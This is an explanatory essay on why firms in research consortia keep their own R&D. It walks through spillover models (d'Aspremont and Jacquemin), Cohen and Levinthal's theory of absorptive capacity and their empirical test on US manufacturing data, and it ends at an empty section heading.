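# Absorptive capacity and why firms in research consortia keep their own R&D

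## Why members of a research consortium might pay for research twice

A research consortium is a group of firms, often direct competitors, that jointly fund research and share its results. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives as examples the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States, the Very Large-Scale Integration program in Japan and ESPRIT, a European programme for research in information technology. Thousands of firms take part in joint research of this general kind every year, according to *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2021). Most consortium members also keep running their own laboratories, and it is not obvious why.

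Suppose four rival battery makers set up a common laboratory. Each pays in $10 million a year and receives every report, so each gets the results of $40 million of research. Yet each also spends $15 million a year on its own laboratory, where its chemists study the same electrolytes. If the reports contain what a battery maker needs to know, a firm could close its own laboratory, save the $15 million and lose very little.

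Part of that $15 million is easy to explain. Common laboratories tend to do general, early-stage research, and someone still has to turn the results into a battery that a particular factory can make. No firm wants to do that work in front of its rivals. The puzzle is why firms spend the rest on in-house research in fields that the consortium already covers.

The OECD's *Glossary, annexes and complementary material*, which accompanies its manual for collecting research statistics, defines research and development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that others can get without paying for it. In economists' models, a research joint venture (RJV) is an agreement by which firms set their R&D to maximise joint profit, share results, or both, while still competing in the product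 market. Setting budgets together and sharing results are separate choices with separate effects. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, report the earlier finding that firms which do both have lower prices and higher profits than firms which do only one or neither.

The last term is absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to use. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) introduced the term, which is the basis of the best-known explanation of why consortium members might pay for research twice. Paying twice is puzzling only under an older view of knowledge, in which a firm needs no such ability.

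### Knowledge as a nearly free good

The older view comes from Richard Nelson's 1959 article on the economics of basic research and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is an unusual good because it can cost a great deal to produce but often costs very little to pass on. If passing it on cost nothing, the efficient policy would be to give it free to everyone who could use it, as soon as it existed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) makes the same point in terms of prices. Some research has a very high fixed cost, but the cost of one more user is near zero, and society generally gains most when the price equals that additional cost.

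But a price of zero brings in no money to fund laboratories. A firm that charges more has trouble keeping its monopoly, because any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost. Buyers also cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it. Economists now often call this problem Arrow's paradox.

Patents only partly help. Arrow gives the example of a metal that is found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. A patent might make users of the metal pay. But another inventor who hears the news may test chemically related metals, which also makes use of the discovery. A patent law that traced and charged for every such use would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". So the discoverer collects only a fraction of what the discovery is worth, and private firms do too little research. The shortfall is worst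 in basic research, which is used mainly as an input to other people's research.

When a firm's findings benefit its rivals at almost no cost to them, each firm would like to free-ride on the others' research. The National Academies' *Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information in the Public Domain* (2003) asks why people should offer to bear any of an idea's initial costs if its benefits spill over to them as soon as its discoverer reveals it.

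Nelson also explained why some firms do basic research anyway. As Cohen and Levinthal summarise his article, a diversified firm can better exploit wide-ranging and unpredictable results because it sells enough different products that an unexpected result is likely to be useful for one of them. But Nelson thought most of this research belonged outside firms. In Nelson (2006), *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, he recalls arguing that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for it because they are far more used to publishing what they find.

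Arrow too wanted money from outside the market, mainly from government. But he ended his paper by suggesting a larger role for other kinds of organisation, including research institutes financed by industries, which are much like consortia. If firms can't stop knowledge from leaking to rivals, one remedy is for the rivals to share the cost of the research from the start. In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) credit Michael Spence with pointing to joint ventures as a remedy for spillovers in 1984. There was still no detailed account of when this remedy helps.

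### Two firms that cut costs and then compete

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin supplied one in 1988, in an article of five pages. Two firms make the same product. In the first stage each chooses how much R&D to do, and the only effect of R&D is to make production cheaper. In the second stage each chooses how much to produce, knowing what both have spent, and the market price falls as total output rises. Write x for a firm's own R&D and X for its rival's. The firm's cost of making one unit is then

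unit cost = A − x − βX

where A is the cost before any research. The spillover coefficient β, which lies between 0 and 1, says how much a unit of the rival's R&D is worth to the firm relative to a unit of its own. With β at 0.3, research that cuts the rival's unit cost by a dollar also cuts the firm's by 30 cents. R&D becomes more expensive the more of it a firm does: doubling x quadruples the bill.

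The two firms can choose their R&D levels separately, each maximising its own profit, or together, maximising the sum of their profits. In both cases, they then compete in output.

The two regimes differ because cooperating firms take into account how each firm's R&D affects the other, while a firm acting alone does not. An extra unit of R&D lowers the rival's cost by β, which helps the rival. It also lowers the first firm's own cost by a full unit, which hurts the rival by making the first firm a tougher competitor. With linear demand, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its competitor's, so the net effect on the rival is proportional to 2β − 1, which is zero when β is 0.5.

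A firm acting alone has an incentive to do R&D proportional to 2 − β, which is its gain from lower costs minus its loss from helping its competitor. Cooperating firms also count the effect on the other firm, 2β − 1, which brings the incentive to 1 + β. This is larger than 2 − β exactly when β is above 0.5. Cooperation therefore increases R&D above that threshold, where each firm's research mostly helps the other, and reduces it below the threshold, where the research mostly hurts the other.

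Suppose the price is 20 minus total output, the starting unit cost is 10, and R&D costs x². D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas then give the following results, where welfare is the firms' profits plus consumers' gain from buying at the market price.

| Spillover coefficient β | R&D per firm: separate / joint | Profit per firm: separate / joint | Welfare: separate / joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
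| 0.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 12.3 / 13.2 | 63 / 58 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 14.8 / 14.8 | 69 / 69 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 / 3.1 | 16.2 / 17.4 | 71 / 89 |

Welfare rises and falls with R&D because more research means lower costs, more output and a lower price. In this model, cooperation cannot push research too high, since even cooperating firms ignore what consumers gain and so do less than the socially best amount.

The profit column shows that firms gain from cooperating at a spillover of 0.2 as well as at 0.8, so rivals' desire to do research together is no evidence that the public benefits. Leahy and Neary describe cooperation in the low-spillover case as a partial surrogate for collusion in the product market. Collusion is also a concern outside the model. Most empirical work on RJVs assumes that members keep competing in the product market, as Sovinsky notes, although many of them are rivals with something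 to gain from weaker competition.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also analyzed two firms that cooperate on everything, including output. When spillovers are large, such a monopoly does the most research of the three arrangements, because it keeps more of the gains, but it produces the least output. Cooperating on research and then competing on output gives the most output, and is roughly what American and European antitrust rules allowed. The 1988 article got a ranking wrong for small spillovers because of a reversed inequality. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum under the same title. When β is 0.4 or less, firms that cooperate on nothing come closest to the socially best amount of research.

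The two economists called their model a very partial example, but it shaped how people thought about consortia. Later work extended the results to industries with many firms. Readers usually found the results encouraging. They reasoned that real spillovers are probably high and that a consortium raises them further by sharing its results, so spillovers should normally exceed the threshold above which joint research is beneficial.

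### Results that arrive without effort

The problem is the last term of the cost formula, which lowers a firm's unit cost by βX whatever its own x is, even if the firm employs no researchers and x is zero. Leahy and Neary make this assumption explicit by using a separate symbol, y, for the part of rivals' R&D that a firm can use. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is the special case where y equals X, so a firm can use all of its rival's R&D and β only sets how much that R&D is worth.

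When the firms in the model cooperate, each has a laboratory only because the cost of R&D rises faster than the amount done. If x units of R&D cost x², two laboratories doing one unit each cost 2 in total, while a single laboratory doing two units costs 4. When results are fully shared and β is 1, each firm's cost falls by x + X, regardless of which laboratory did the work. If R&D instead has the large fixed costs that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco describes, one common laboratory can easily be cheaper than several. In this reasoning, a battery maker doesn't need its own chemists to understand the common laboratory's reports, so the $15 million in the earlier example looks like waste, at least the part spent on questions the consortium is already paying to answer.

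Economists' models mostly treated cooperative and non-cooperative R&D as substitutes, so that more of one means less need for the other. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, a later paper, describes the literature on early-stage joint research this way. Its own model, which is much closer to how consortium members behave, lets firms do both at once. The two kinds of R&D reinforce each other in this model because the information that partners share also helps the research they do separately. With two firms, cooperative R&D makes up between 20% and 80% of the total.

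Economists who held the older view partly recognised that using knowledge is costly. Arrow remarks in passing that an entrepreneur picks up knowledge of demand and production conditions automatically, while others can get it "only with special effort". In their 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin say that β equals 1 when results are perfectly communicated and utilised, and they give integrated laboratories as an example. But this combines communication and utilisation in a single number, so a low β could reflect a failure of either. An agreement to share will raise β if it is low because firms keep secrets, but sending more reports will do little if the recipients cannot make sense of them.

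According to a National Academies text, the standard account ignores the cost of training people to use new information, but this is defensible because the cost is fixed. Teaching someone to read the periodic table may be expensive, but that person can then keep using it at no further cost. This argument seems right for the periodic table but is less convincing for battery chemistry, where much of the knowledge a chemist will need in five years does not exist yet, and the training may have to consist of doing the research.

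Explanations differ on why consortium members also do their own research. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm does its own research in order to learn, because without it the firm could not exploit what the consortium finds. A strategic explanation is that a firm chooses the amount and kind of its research based on how much it will learn from its rivals and how much it will reveal to them. A third is that in-house research gives a firm access to scientific networks, since outside scientists talk most freely to people who do and publish science themselves. Some scholars of alliances see a race in which each partner keeps its own researchers to learn more from the others than they learn from it. It is also possible that members have no good reason to keep their own research, in which case outside research can replace it and they really are paying twice.

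## The case that only firms that do research can use outside research

If a battery maker closed its laboratory, it would still receive every report from the consortium's shared laboratory, but in Cohen and Levinthal's view, nobody at the firm could do much with them after a few years. Their argument starts with how one person remembers things, moves to how people in a laboratory talk to each other, and ends with a firm's decision to enter or leave a field of technology.

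### How one person learns

People remember a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have. Someone who knows a lot about a subject can make more of these links, so they learn the idea faster and use it more easily later. Cohen and Levinthal take this from the psychology of the 1970s and 1980s. One textbook they quote uses vocabulary as an example. A word is only a label for a body of knowledge, so someone who lacks that knowledge won't learn the word by hearing it many times. People can also learn to repeat something without being able to apply it.

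According to this argument, learning is cumulative and easiest close to what a person already knows, so expertise changes slowly. A chemist who has spent ten years on liquid electrolytes can follow a new paper on liquid electrolytes in an afternoon, but may need months to judge one on ceramics.

Cohen and Levinthal's best illustration is a 1984 study of students learning the programming language LISP. For some it was their first programming language, while others already knew Pascal. Cohen and Levinthal report that the Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant. The two languages look very different on the page, so the advantage probably didn't come from familiar notation.

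In *The Process of Learning LISP*, Conrad and Anderson used the records of a tutoring program to time 43 students on each piece of code over 12 lessons. With practice held constant, the time students needed for a newly introduced rule fell by about 6% with each lesson, against 3% for rules from earlier lessons. Students had not practised the new rules in earlier lessons, so they seem to have become better at learning LISP rules in general. The gains shrank or reversed in lessons on conditionals and recursion, where the code has a different structure from what the students had learned before.

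All this shows that a reader of research reports needs a background in the subject, but a firm's chemists could get that background from courses and journals without the firm doing research. Cohen and Levinthal give two arguments that the firm still has to do research.

Brief exposure is not enough. People remember material better the more they work on it, and a skill they stop practising too early helps them little with the next problem. Conrad and Anderson's students show this on a small scale. They were about a third faster the second time they used a new rule than the first time, when they had only read about it.

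The other argument is that learning what others have found takes nearly the same ability as finding things out oneself. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of students who wrote programs by analogy with worked examples. The students succeeded to the extent that they understood why the examples worked. Similarly, a chemist who reads that an additive doubled the life of a cell has to work out why it helped, and whether it would still help with a different salt, before using the result. That takes much the same thinking as research.

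The rest of the case depends heavily on this step, which is plausible but not proved. Evidence from students in a programming course may not apply to an industrial laboratory. Cohen and Levinthal also say that firms can build absorptive capacity through manufacturing, since people who run a production line are better at spotting ways to automate it, and by sending staff for advanced technical training. So the claim that only firms that do research can use outside research is too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing where the knowledge is too new to learn in a factory or a classroom.

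### From one chemist to a whole firm

The battery maker could keep one excellent chemist to read everything the consortium produces, which would cost far less than $15 million a year. Researchers who study laboratories call such a person a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside work and translates it into terms that colleagues understand.

Gatekeepers seem to help only with some kinds of work. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, studied 61 projects at the research facility of a large American corporation. They defined gatekeepers as people who ranked in the top fifth both for technical conversation within their department and for conversation with outsiders. Projects that depended on the firm's own products and procedures performed better with a gatekeeper than without one. Research projects did better without a gatekeeper, and when all their members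 talked to outsiders directly. Their explanation is that scientists in different firms share terms and methods, while engineers in different firms may define the same problem differently.

That already weakens the plan to keep one chemist, because a consortium's reports are mostly research. Cohen and Levinthal add two objections. First, the people who listen to the gatekeeper need some background to understand the translation, and they need more of it when their specialities are far apart. Second, when a technology is changing quickly, nobody can predict which part of the firm will use a piece of news. A report on electrolytes might matter most to the person who designs the casing. The firm is then better off with many people in touch with outside work, and a group who each know enough chemistry to follow that work and explain it to each other is close to being a laboratory.

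Cohen and Levinthal say that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities, because knowledge has to get from whoever first understands it to whoever can use it, possibly through several departments. Employees also need to know who knows what.

There is a trade-off in how alike these people should be. Colleagues with the same training and shorthand talk to each other efficiently, but they will all miss the same things. If everyone has a different background, almost any outside idea will make sense to someone, who may then be unable to explain it to anyone else. Cohen and Levinthal recommend partial overlap. They point to Japanese firms that moved their researchers through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time, which gave the researchers something in common with those departments and made their backgrounds more varied.

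Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked at what happens to groups that stay together for a long time. Engineers use the phrase "not invented here" for a team's belief that outsiders have nothing to teach it. Managers rated the performance of 50 project groups on a seven-point scale. Here are the average ratings by how long members had been on the project:

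| Average time on the project | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1.5 years | 4.3 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.9 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.9 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.8 |
| 5 years or more | 4.1 |

Among groups whose members had averaged at least 2.5 years together, the longer-standing ones also talked less with professionals outside the company. Members' ages did not explain the fall in performance. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that a group's private language may have become so specialised that it blocked outside knowledge. This fits only part of the evidence, because *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), the published version of the study, also links the decline to less communication among the group's own members, and a private language should make that communication easier. Perhaps members communicate less because, after six years together, they have less to tell each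 other.

### Why a firm can't simply buy the ability

If absorptive capacity is in people's heads, a firm could close its laboratory now and, when the consortium produces something useful, hire the right people, bring in a consultant or buy a company that already has the expertise. Cohen and Levinthal think these options have limited value when the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other activities.

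Their reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself. To use a new electrolyte, someone has to know which coating machine will corrode, which supplier is unreliable and which manager can approve a trial run. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't write it down, and they learn it only by working there. A new recruit may know the science but nothing about the factory. Splitting the two kinds of knowledge between different people does not solve the problem, because a person needs some of both to see that one bears on the other.

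Cohen and Levinthal illustrate this with V. A. Vyssotsky's 1977 explanation of why the telephone company AT&T had its own research arm, Bell Labs, instead of paying outside organisations for research. He wrote that the company's researchers had to be free to think up new approaches but also "closely coupled to the problems and challenges where innovation is needed". With luck, he thought, this combination would produce insights that helped the telephone system. His paper states the idea well, but it was about how Bell Labs innovated, so it was unlikely to conclude that AT&T should contract the work out.

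Better evidence comes from *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (Lee and Allen, 1981), an early version of a study that Cohen and Levinthal cite. Lee and Allen asked the professionals at a corporate research facility whom they had talked to about technical matters on randomly chosen days over 15 weeks. They compared 68 people who had been there for less than two years with 175 who had been there longer. They chose two years because an earlier study had found that new technical staff took about that long to become part of an organisation's network.

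About 70% of the newcomers had worked elsewhere before, and on average they published more than the veterans. A firm might hire such people for their outside knowledge, but they talked less with colleagues than the veterans did, and the gap was widest in the development of new products and processes. On development projects where technology or markets were changing fast, newcomers had a sixth as many contacts with other research divisions as veterans did, and less than half as many with marketing. The fast-changing projects with more of these contacts tended to perform better.

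The problem was much milder for researchers. New researchers also had fewer contacts with other divisions, but Lee and Allen found no sign that this hurt their projects. They think the reason is that the terms and standards of research vary less from one organisation to another, so a new researcher can start work without first learning new ones.

This weakens the argument from hiring as an explanation of why consortium members keep their own R&D. Researchers are the people best placed to understand a common laboratory's early-stage results, and they are also the easiest to hire from outside. The serious difficulties with outside hires were in product development, which consortium members do separately anyway. The evidence is also narrower than it looks. Lee and Allen, Katz and Tushman, and Katz and Allen all describe a facility with about 735 employees, 345 of them professionals, so they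 almost certainly studied the same laboratory. Lee and Allen describe its technology as relatively mature.

### Lockout

Cohen and Levinthal think the harm from lacking knowledge grows over time, because a firm's existing absorptive capacity helps it build more. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may suffer what they call lockout, where it can never again use new knowledge from that field, however valuable that knowledge becomes.

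It has two causes, and an example shows how they combine. Suppose a battery maker can stay active in solid electrolytes for $5 million. A successful solid battery would be worth $100 million to the firm, but it estimates the chance of success at 10% and decides to stop. A few years later, the consortium reports a result that would lead anyone who understands the field to raise that estimate to 40%.

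A competitor that kept its researchers expects to gain $40 million by spending another $5 million, so it goes ahead. The firm that left does not understand why the result matters, so it still puts the chance of success at 10%, for an expected gain of $10 million. To go ahead, it would have to hire a team and teach it everything the field had learned in the meantime, which might cost $45 million.

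Suppose a consultant convinces the firm that the chance really is 40%. The firm should still stay out, because $40 million is less than $45 million. Being wrong about the field and facing a high cost of returning to it are separate obstacles, and here either one is enough to keep the firm out. Cohen and Levinthal later formally modeled such investment decisions in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, where absorptive capacity also lets a firm predict technological advances more accurately.

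They describe another way neglect can sustain itself. Firms usually look for new technology when they fall short of some goal. A firm with expertise in a field sets its goals by what the technology could do, so it keeps finding reasons to search. A firm with little expertise judges itself by profits or market share, and may see nothing wrong until those fall.

The real cases Cohen and Levinthal mention are suggestive at best. Some calculator manufacturers left the industry when it switched from electromechanical to electronic parts. When Monsanto stopped making a type of silicon, the economist Robert Reich worried that it had stepped off a "technological escalator" and would find it hard to get back on. Lockout would explain both cases, but firms also leave industries because prices collapse or because they have better uses for their money. Evidence of lockout would have to come from firms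 that wanted to return, or would have wanted to if they had understood the field, but could not do so at a reasonable cost.

From outside, lockout can look just like the "not invented here" attitude, because in both cases a firm turns down a good idea that came from elsewhere. But a team with the attitude could understand the idea but doesn't take it seriously, while a locked-out firm lacks the knowledge to appreciate or use it. Each decision that led to lockout may have been sensible. In the example, stopping was reasonable at 10% if the firm had a better use for its $5 million, and so was staying out later. Cohen and Levinthal say such resistance may look pathological only in retrospect. New team members or a strict order from senior management might cure the attitude, but a locked-out firm would have to rebuild its knowledge, and might be right not to.

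### What a consortium's members still have to pay for

Cohen and Levinthal apply this argument to cooperative research. They say a firm's contribution to a joint venture is only part of what it must spend to benefit from the venture. In fast-moving fields, members must also invest in their own ability to use the results. On this view, part of the battery maker's $15 million pays for the ability to use the other $40 million of research.

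Cohen and Levinthal use the same idea to explain two facts about consortia reported by other researchers. Joint ventures were more common in industries with mature technologies than in fast-moving ones, contrary to the impression the press gave. Ventures also came under growing pressure to concentrate on short-term goals, whether they had begun with basic or applied research. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that firms start ventures where the results will be easy to use, or move towards such work later. They call this a partial explanation, and there are obvious alternatives. Firms in fast-moving fields may have more secrets to protect, and managers who pay for a consortium every year may want results to show for it.

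The explanation also complicates the larger argument. If consortia are most common where members can easily absorb the results, the need to absorb them should be a weak reason for in-house research there. One reply is that results are easy to use in a mature field because members already work in it every day. Cohen and Levinthal say that firms build absorptive capacity as a by-product of routine activity when the new knowledge is close to what they already know. In that case, a member still needs its existing expertise, but not necessarily a research programme whose main purpose is learning.

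How much expertise a member firm needs also depends on the form of the results. Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation to spread faster when it is fully built into equipment than when its users need expertise. They saw the effort to make computers "user friendly" as an example. Personal computers at first spread faster among people and firms with experience of larger machines, and an easier machine would require less of that experience. Members of a consortium would therefore need much less expertise to use a finished coating machine than to use 400 pages on electrolyte chemistry. A battery maker could also send some of its chemists to work in the consortium's laboratory for a couple of years. They would bring back much of the tacit knowledge that a report leaves out, although the firm would still need colleagues who could understand them.

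The argument gives a firm a reason to spend something on research in the consortium's field, but it does not establish how much. The right amount might be $2 million or $15 million. Cohen and Levinthal have little confidence that firms reach even an appropriate level of spending, let alone the best one, because absorptive capacity is intangible and its benefits are indirect. They think firms are most likely to spend too little when useful knowledge comes from a field unrelated to their current work. A firm would then have to pay for learning as a separate project, and it may not think of doing so, because it needs some knowledge of a field to judge what more would be worth.

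## The two-faces model of R&D and its first test

By 1989 Cohen and Levinthal had put this argument into a model of how much a firm should spend on research. In the model, R&D produces both new information and the ability to learn, which they called the two faces of R&D. The model predicts which industries should spend more than others, though not whether a battery maker should spend $2 million or $15 million. They checked its predictions against data.

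### The return on one more dollar

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the research that lowers a firm's costs is x + βX, its own R&D plus a fixed share of its rival's. Cohen and Levinthal's version is

z = x + γ(x, δ) · (βX + K)

where z is the firm's knowledge. K is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the results of university and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the firm can use. It rises with the firm's own R&D and falls with the difficulty of absorption, δ. Rivals' results and university science both have to pass through γ, so a firm that can absorb nothing gains nothing from either.

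A firm's profit rises with its own knowledge and falls with its rivals' knowledge. Let a be the profit it gains from one more unit of its own knowledge, and b the profit it loses when one of its m rivals gains a unit. If the firms are all alike and a dollar of R&D produces one unit of knowledge, each firm should increase its R&D until another dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

a + a·γₓ·(βX + K) − m·b·β·γ = 1

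Here γₓ is how much another dollar of R&D raises absorptive capacity. The direct gain, a, comes from what the firm itself discovers. The middle term is the learning gain. The extra dollar makes the firm slightly better at using everything in the brackets, and each unit it gains this way is also worth a. The last term is the loss from rivals who absorb the firm's results. A share β of each dollar's worth of research leaks out, each rival can use a fraction γ of that, and every unit a rival uses costs the firm b.

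If absorption takes no effort, γ is 1 and γₓ is zero, so the learning gain disappears. The remaining two terms match the free-absorption condition in *Spillovers Reconsidered* (Graevenitz, 2004). For d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two firms, a is twice b, so the incentive is proportional to 2 − β, as in their model. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) adds absorptive capacity to the same duopoly and gets a condition with the same three parts.

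In the older models, spillovers could only discourage R&D by a firm that competes with the recipients. In the two-faces model, the spillover parameter β appears twice, with opposite signs. When more knowledge leaks between firms, each firm loses more to its rivals but also has more to learn, and it can learn only by doing its own research.

### An example with four battery makers

Each of the four battery makers has a $15 million laboratory, so each firm's rivals do a total of $45 million of R&D. Suppose a firm gains 80 cents from each extra dollar's worth of knowledge it has, and each rival loses 20 cents. The model doesn't include a consortium, but the common laboratory's output of $40 million can be used as K.

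Let a firm's absorptive capacity be x/(x + s), where x is its own R&D and s is the amount of R&D it needs to use half of the outside knowledge. Each battery maker can use three quarters of that knowledge in an easier field, where s is $5 million, and half in a harder field, where s is $15 million. The table gives the return, in cents, on one more dollar of R&D.

| Field | Spillover β | Direct gain | Learning gain | Loss to rivals | Total |
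| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effort needed | 0.2 | 80 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| No effort needed | 0.6 | 80 | 0 | 36 | 44 |
| Easier | 0.2 | 80 | 49 | 9 | 120 |
| Easier | 0.6 | 80 | 67 | 27 | 120 |
| Harder | 0.2 | 80 | 65 | 6 | 139 |
| Harder | 0.6 | 80 | 89 | 18 | 151 |

When absorption takes no effort, more leakage makes research less worthwhile, which is the traditional result. In the easier field the two effects of leakage cancel out, and in the harder field more leakage makes research more worthwhile. Wherever the total return is above 100 cents, each firm should spend more than $15 million. The return falls as the firm spends more, because each further dollar adds less to its absorptive capacity.

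For identical firms, spillovers raise the return on R&D if a 1% increase in a firm's R&D raises its absorptive capacity by more than b/a per cent. In the example, b/a is 0.25. A 1% increase in R&D raises absorptive capacity by 0.25% in the easier field and by 0.5% in the harder one.

The rule also shows why the type of competition matters. If each rival's gain cost the firm 40 cents instead of 20, spillovers would no longer raise the return in the harder field. Cohen and Levinthal use "interdependence" for the extent to which a rival's technical advances reduce a firm's profit. They expect it to be weaker in industries with more competition or price-sensitive customers, so spillovers should encourage research more there.

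A firm does more of its own R&D when learning is harder, for two reasons, both shown in the table. With β at 0.6, moving from the easier to the harder field raises the learning gain from 67 to 89 cents, because each dollar of research adds more to the firm's absorptive capacity. The loss to rivals also falls, from 27 to 18 cents, because they too find learning harder and can use less of the firm's research.

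The example also shows why, according to Cohen and Levinthal, consortium members keep their own laboratories. Another dollar of in-house research in the easier field brings in $1.20 with the common laboratory, but would bring in only 80 cents without it, because K would be zero. Joining the consortium therefore gives a member a reason to do more research of its own. If absorption took no effort, the common laboratory would not change the return on in-house research.

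This answer depends on a fixed value of 80 cents per unit of knowledge. If the consortium has already found the best electrolyte, a member's own work on electrolytes may be worth much less than before, and the consortium could then reduce in-house research even though learning takes effort. The formula also rules out duplicated research, because it adds outside results to the firm's own as if they never overlapped. Graevenitz makes this point about the simpler formula x + βX. Leaving out duplication is a serious omission if the question is whether consortium members pay for the same research twice.

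The table also does not show where spending would settle once all four firms had adjusted to each other. Grünfeld says that Cohen and Levinthal analysed only the first-order effects, and supported their conclusions for the full game with numerical simulations in a technical note. His own model, which works out the firms' responses, sometimes gives the opposite result.

Where spillovers raise R&D, firms may still do too little of it. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015) that the increase is relative to a world without spillovers. As in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms ignore consumers' gains, and here each firm also counts its rivals' gains only as a loss to itself.

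### Two problems with the formula

Leahy and Neary have two objections to the way the formula treats absorptive capacity. One is that γ depends on the firm's own R&D but not on how much research its rivals do. Under the formula, a battery maker in the harder field with a $15 million laboratory can use half of its rivals' available results, whether they come from $45 million of research or $4.5 billion. A real laboratory of that size would not have enough people to read half the results of $4.5 billion of research.

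They also object to the assumption that each extra dollar of R&D adds more to absorptive capacity when learning is harder. This is plausible when learning is fairly easy, but it can't be true at every level of difficulty. If nobody outside a rival's laboratory can make sense of its results, the learning gain from more research should be zero.

The battery example gives a more sensible result. If s rises to $45 million, a firm can use only a quarter of what is available. With β at 0.6, its learning gain drops from 89 cents back to 67, and its total return falls from $1.51 to $1.38. Leahy and Neary note that a formula from a 2002 model by Martin avoids the problem, and the example uses that formula in different notation. So the claim that harder learning raises R&D holds only up to a point. Beyond that, the learning gain shrinks, although rivals also find it increasingly hard to use the firm's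 results.

### What makes learning hard

Cohen and Levinthal list several things that make outside knowledge hard to absorb:

- It is complex, or nobody has written it down clearly.
- It isn't aimed at the firm's needs. They expect university research to be poorly targeted in this sense, and the work of contract laboratories and suppliers to be better targeted.
- Each finding builds on earlier ones, so a reader needs to know the earlier ones too.
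- The field moves fast, so a firm needs more staff just to keep up.

Cohen and Levinthal also used this to explain why companies do basic research when most of the findings become public. Nelson had pointed to diversified firms, but they think the particular results may matter less than the background knowledge a firm gains by producing them. That knowledge lets the firm quickly use discoveries made elsewhere and be what they call a fast second, responding soon after a competitor makes a major advance.

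### The test

Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 firms in American manufacturing. A business unit is the part of a firm that works in one line of business, and the sample covered 151 lines. The Federal Trade Commission had collected data on each unit's sales and research spending. Cohen and Levinthal tried to explain the units' R&D intensity in the years 1975 to 1977. R&D intensity is a unit's company-financed R&D as a percentage of its sales and internal transfers.

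Cohen and Levinthal took their data on knowledge from a survey of R&D managers by Richard Levin and colleagues, often called the Yale survey. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of 11 sciences was to technical progress in their line of business. They also rated outside sources of knowledge, such as universities and suppliers. Cohen and Levinthal used the average rating for each line of business to measure how much useful knowledge was available, which corresponds to K in the model.

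They had no direct measure of how hard this knowledge was to learn, so they inferred it from the type of science. They classed biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics as basic sciences, whose findings are seldom aimed at a firm's particular problems and should therefore take more effort to use. They classed the other seven, including metallurgy, materials science and computer science, as applied sciences, whose findings should be easier to use. If the model is right, useful knowledge from a basic science should raise a firm's R&D more than useful knowledge from an applied one.

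The estimates were consistent with this. When Cohen and Levinthal gave all the basic sciences one coefficient and all the applied sciences another, the coefficients were 0.189 and −0.080. For a business unit with sales of $100 million, one more point of relevance was associated with about $189,000 more R&D for a basic science and about $80,000 less for an applied science. The difference between the coefficients was statistically significant at the 1% level with all three of their estimation methods.

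They estimated the equation both with and without the units that did no research, because it was unclear how to treat these cases. About a quarter of the sample had done no R&D in at least one year. The learning environment might affect whether a firm does research at all, but a firm might also need some absorptive capacity before it notices the environment.

The coefficient on applied science was negative, although the test required only that it be smaller than the coefficient on basic science. A learning gain can be small but not negative, so something else must explain the minus sign. One possibility is that firms use outside knowledge in place of their own research when that knowledge is easy enough to absorb.

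The coefficients for outside sources also fell in the expected order. Cohen and Levinthal had ranked universities as the least targeted source, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. However, the gap between the coefficients for universities and government laboratories was not statistically significant, and the other gaps were significant with only some of the methods.

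To test the effect of spillovers, Cohen and Levinthal needed a measure of how much knowledge leaks. Respondents to the survey had rated how well six methods, including patents, secrecy and getting to market first, protected the advantage from a new product or process. They took the score of the most effective method in each line of business and treated a high score as a sign of low spillovers.

Better protection against leakage encouraged R&D more in industries that relied mainly on applied science than in those that relied mainly on basic science. This fits the model's prediction that leakage discourages research less where learning is harder, as it supposedly is in basic science. Better protection also mattered more in industries with a few dominant firms, where rivals' advances should hurt most. The results for customers' sensitivity to price also fit the model but were statistically significant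 with only one method.

These results don't show whether spillovers ever increase R&D overall, so Cohen and Levinthal looked separately at the four broad industries with enough lines of business in the sample: food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. In chemicals and electrical equipment, R&D intensity rose with spillovers, even after they allowed for demand and the relevance of science. The estimates narrowly missed significance at the 5% level when the sample included units that did no research. Cohen and Levinthal say these industry results are not a direct test of their model, though they think the incentive to learn may sometimes outweigh the loss to rivals.

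### Other explanations for the results

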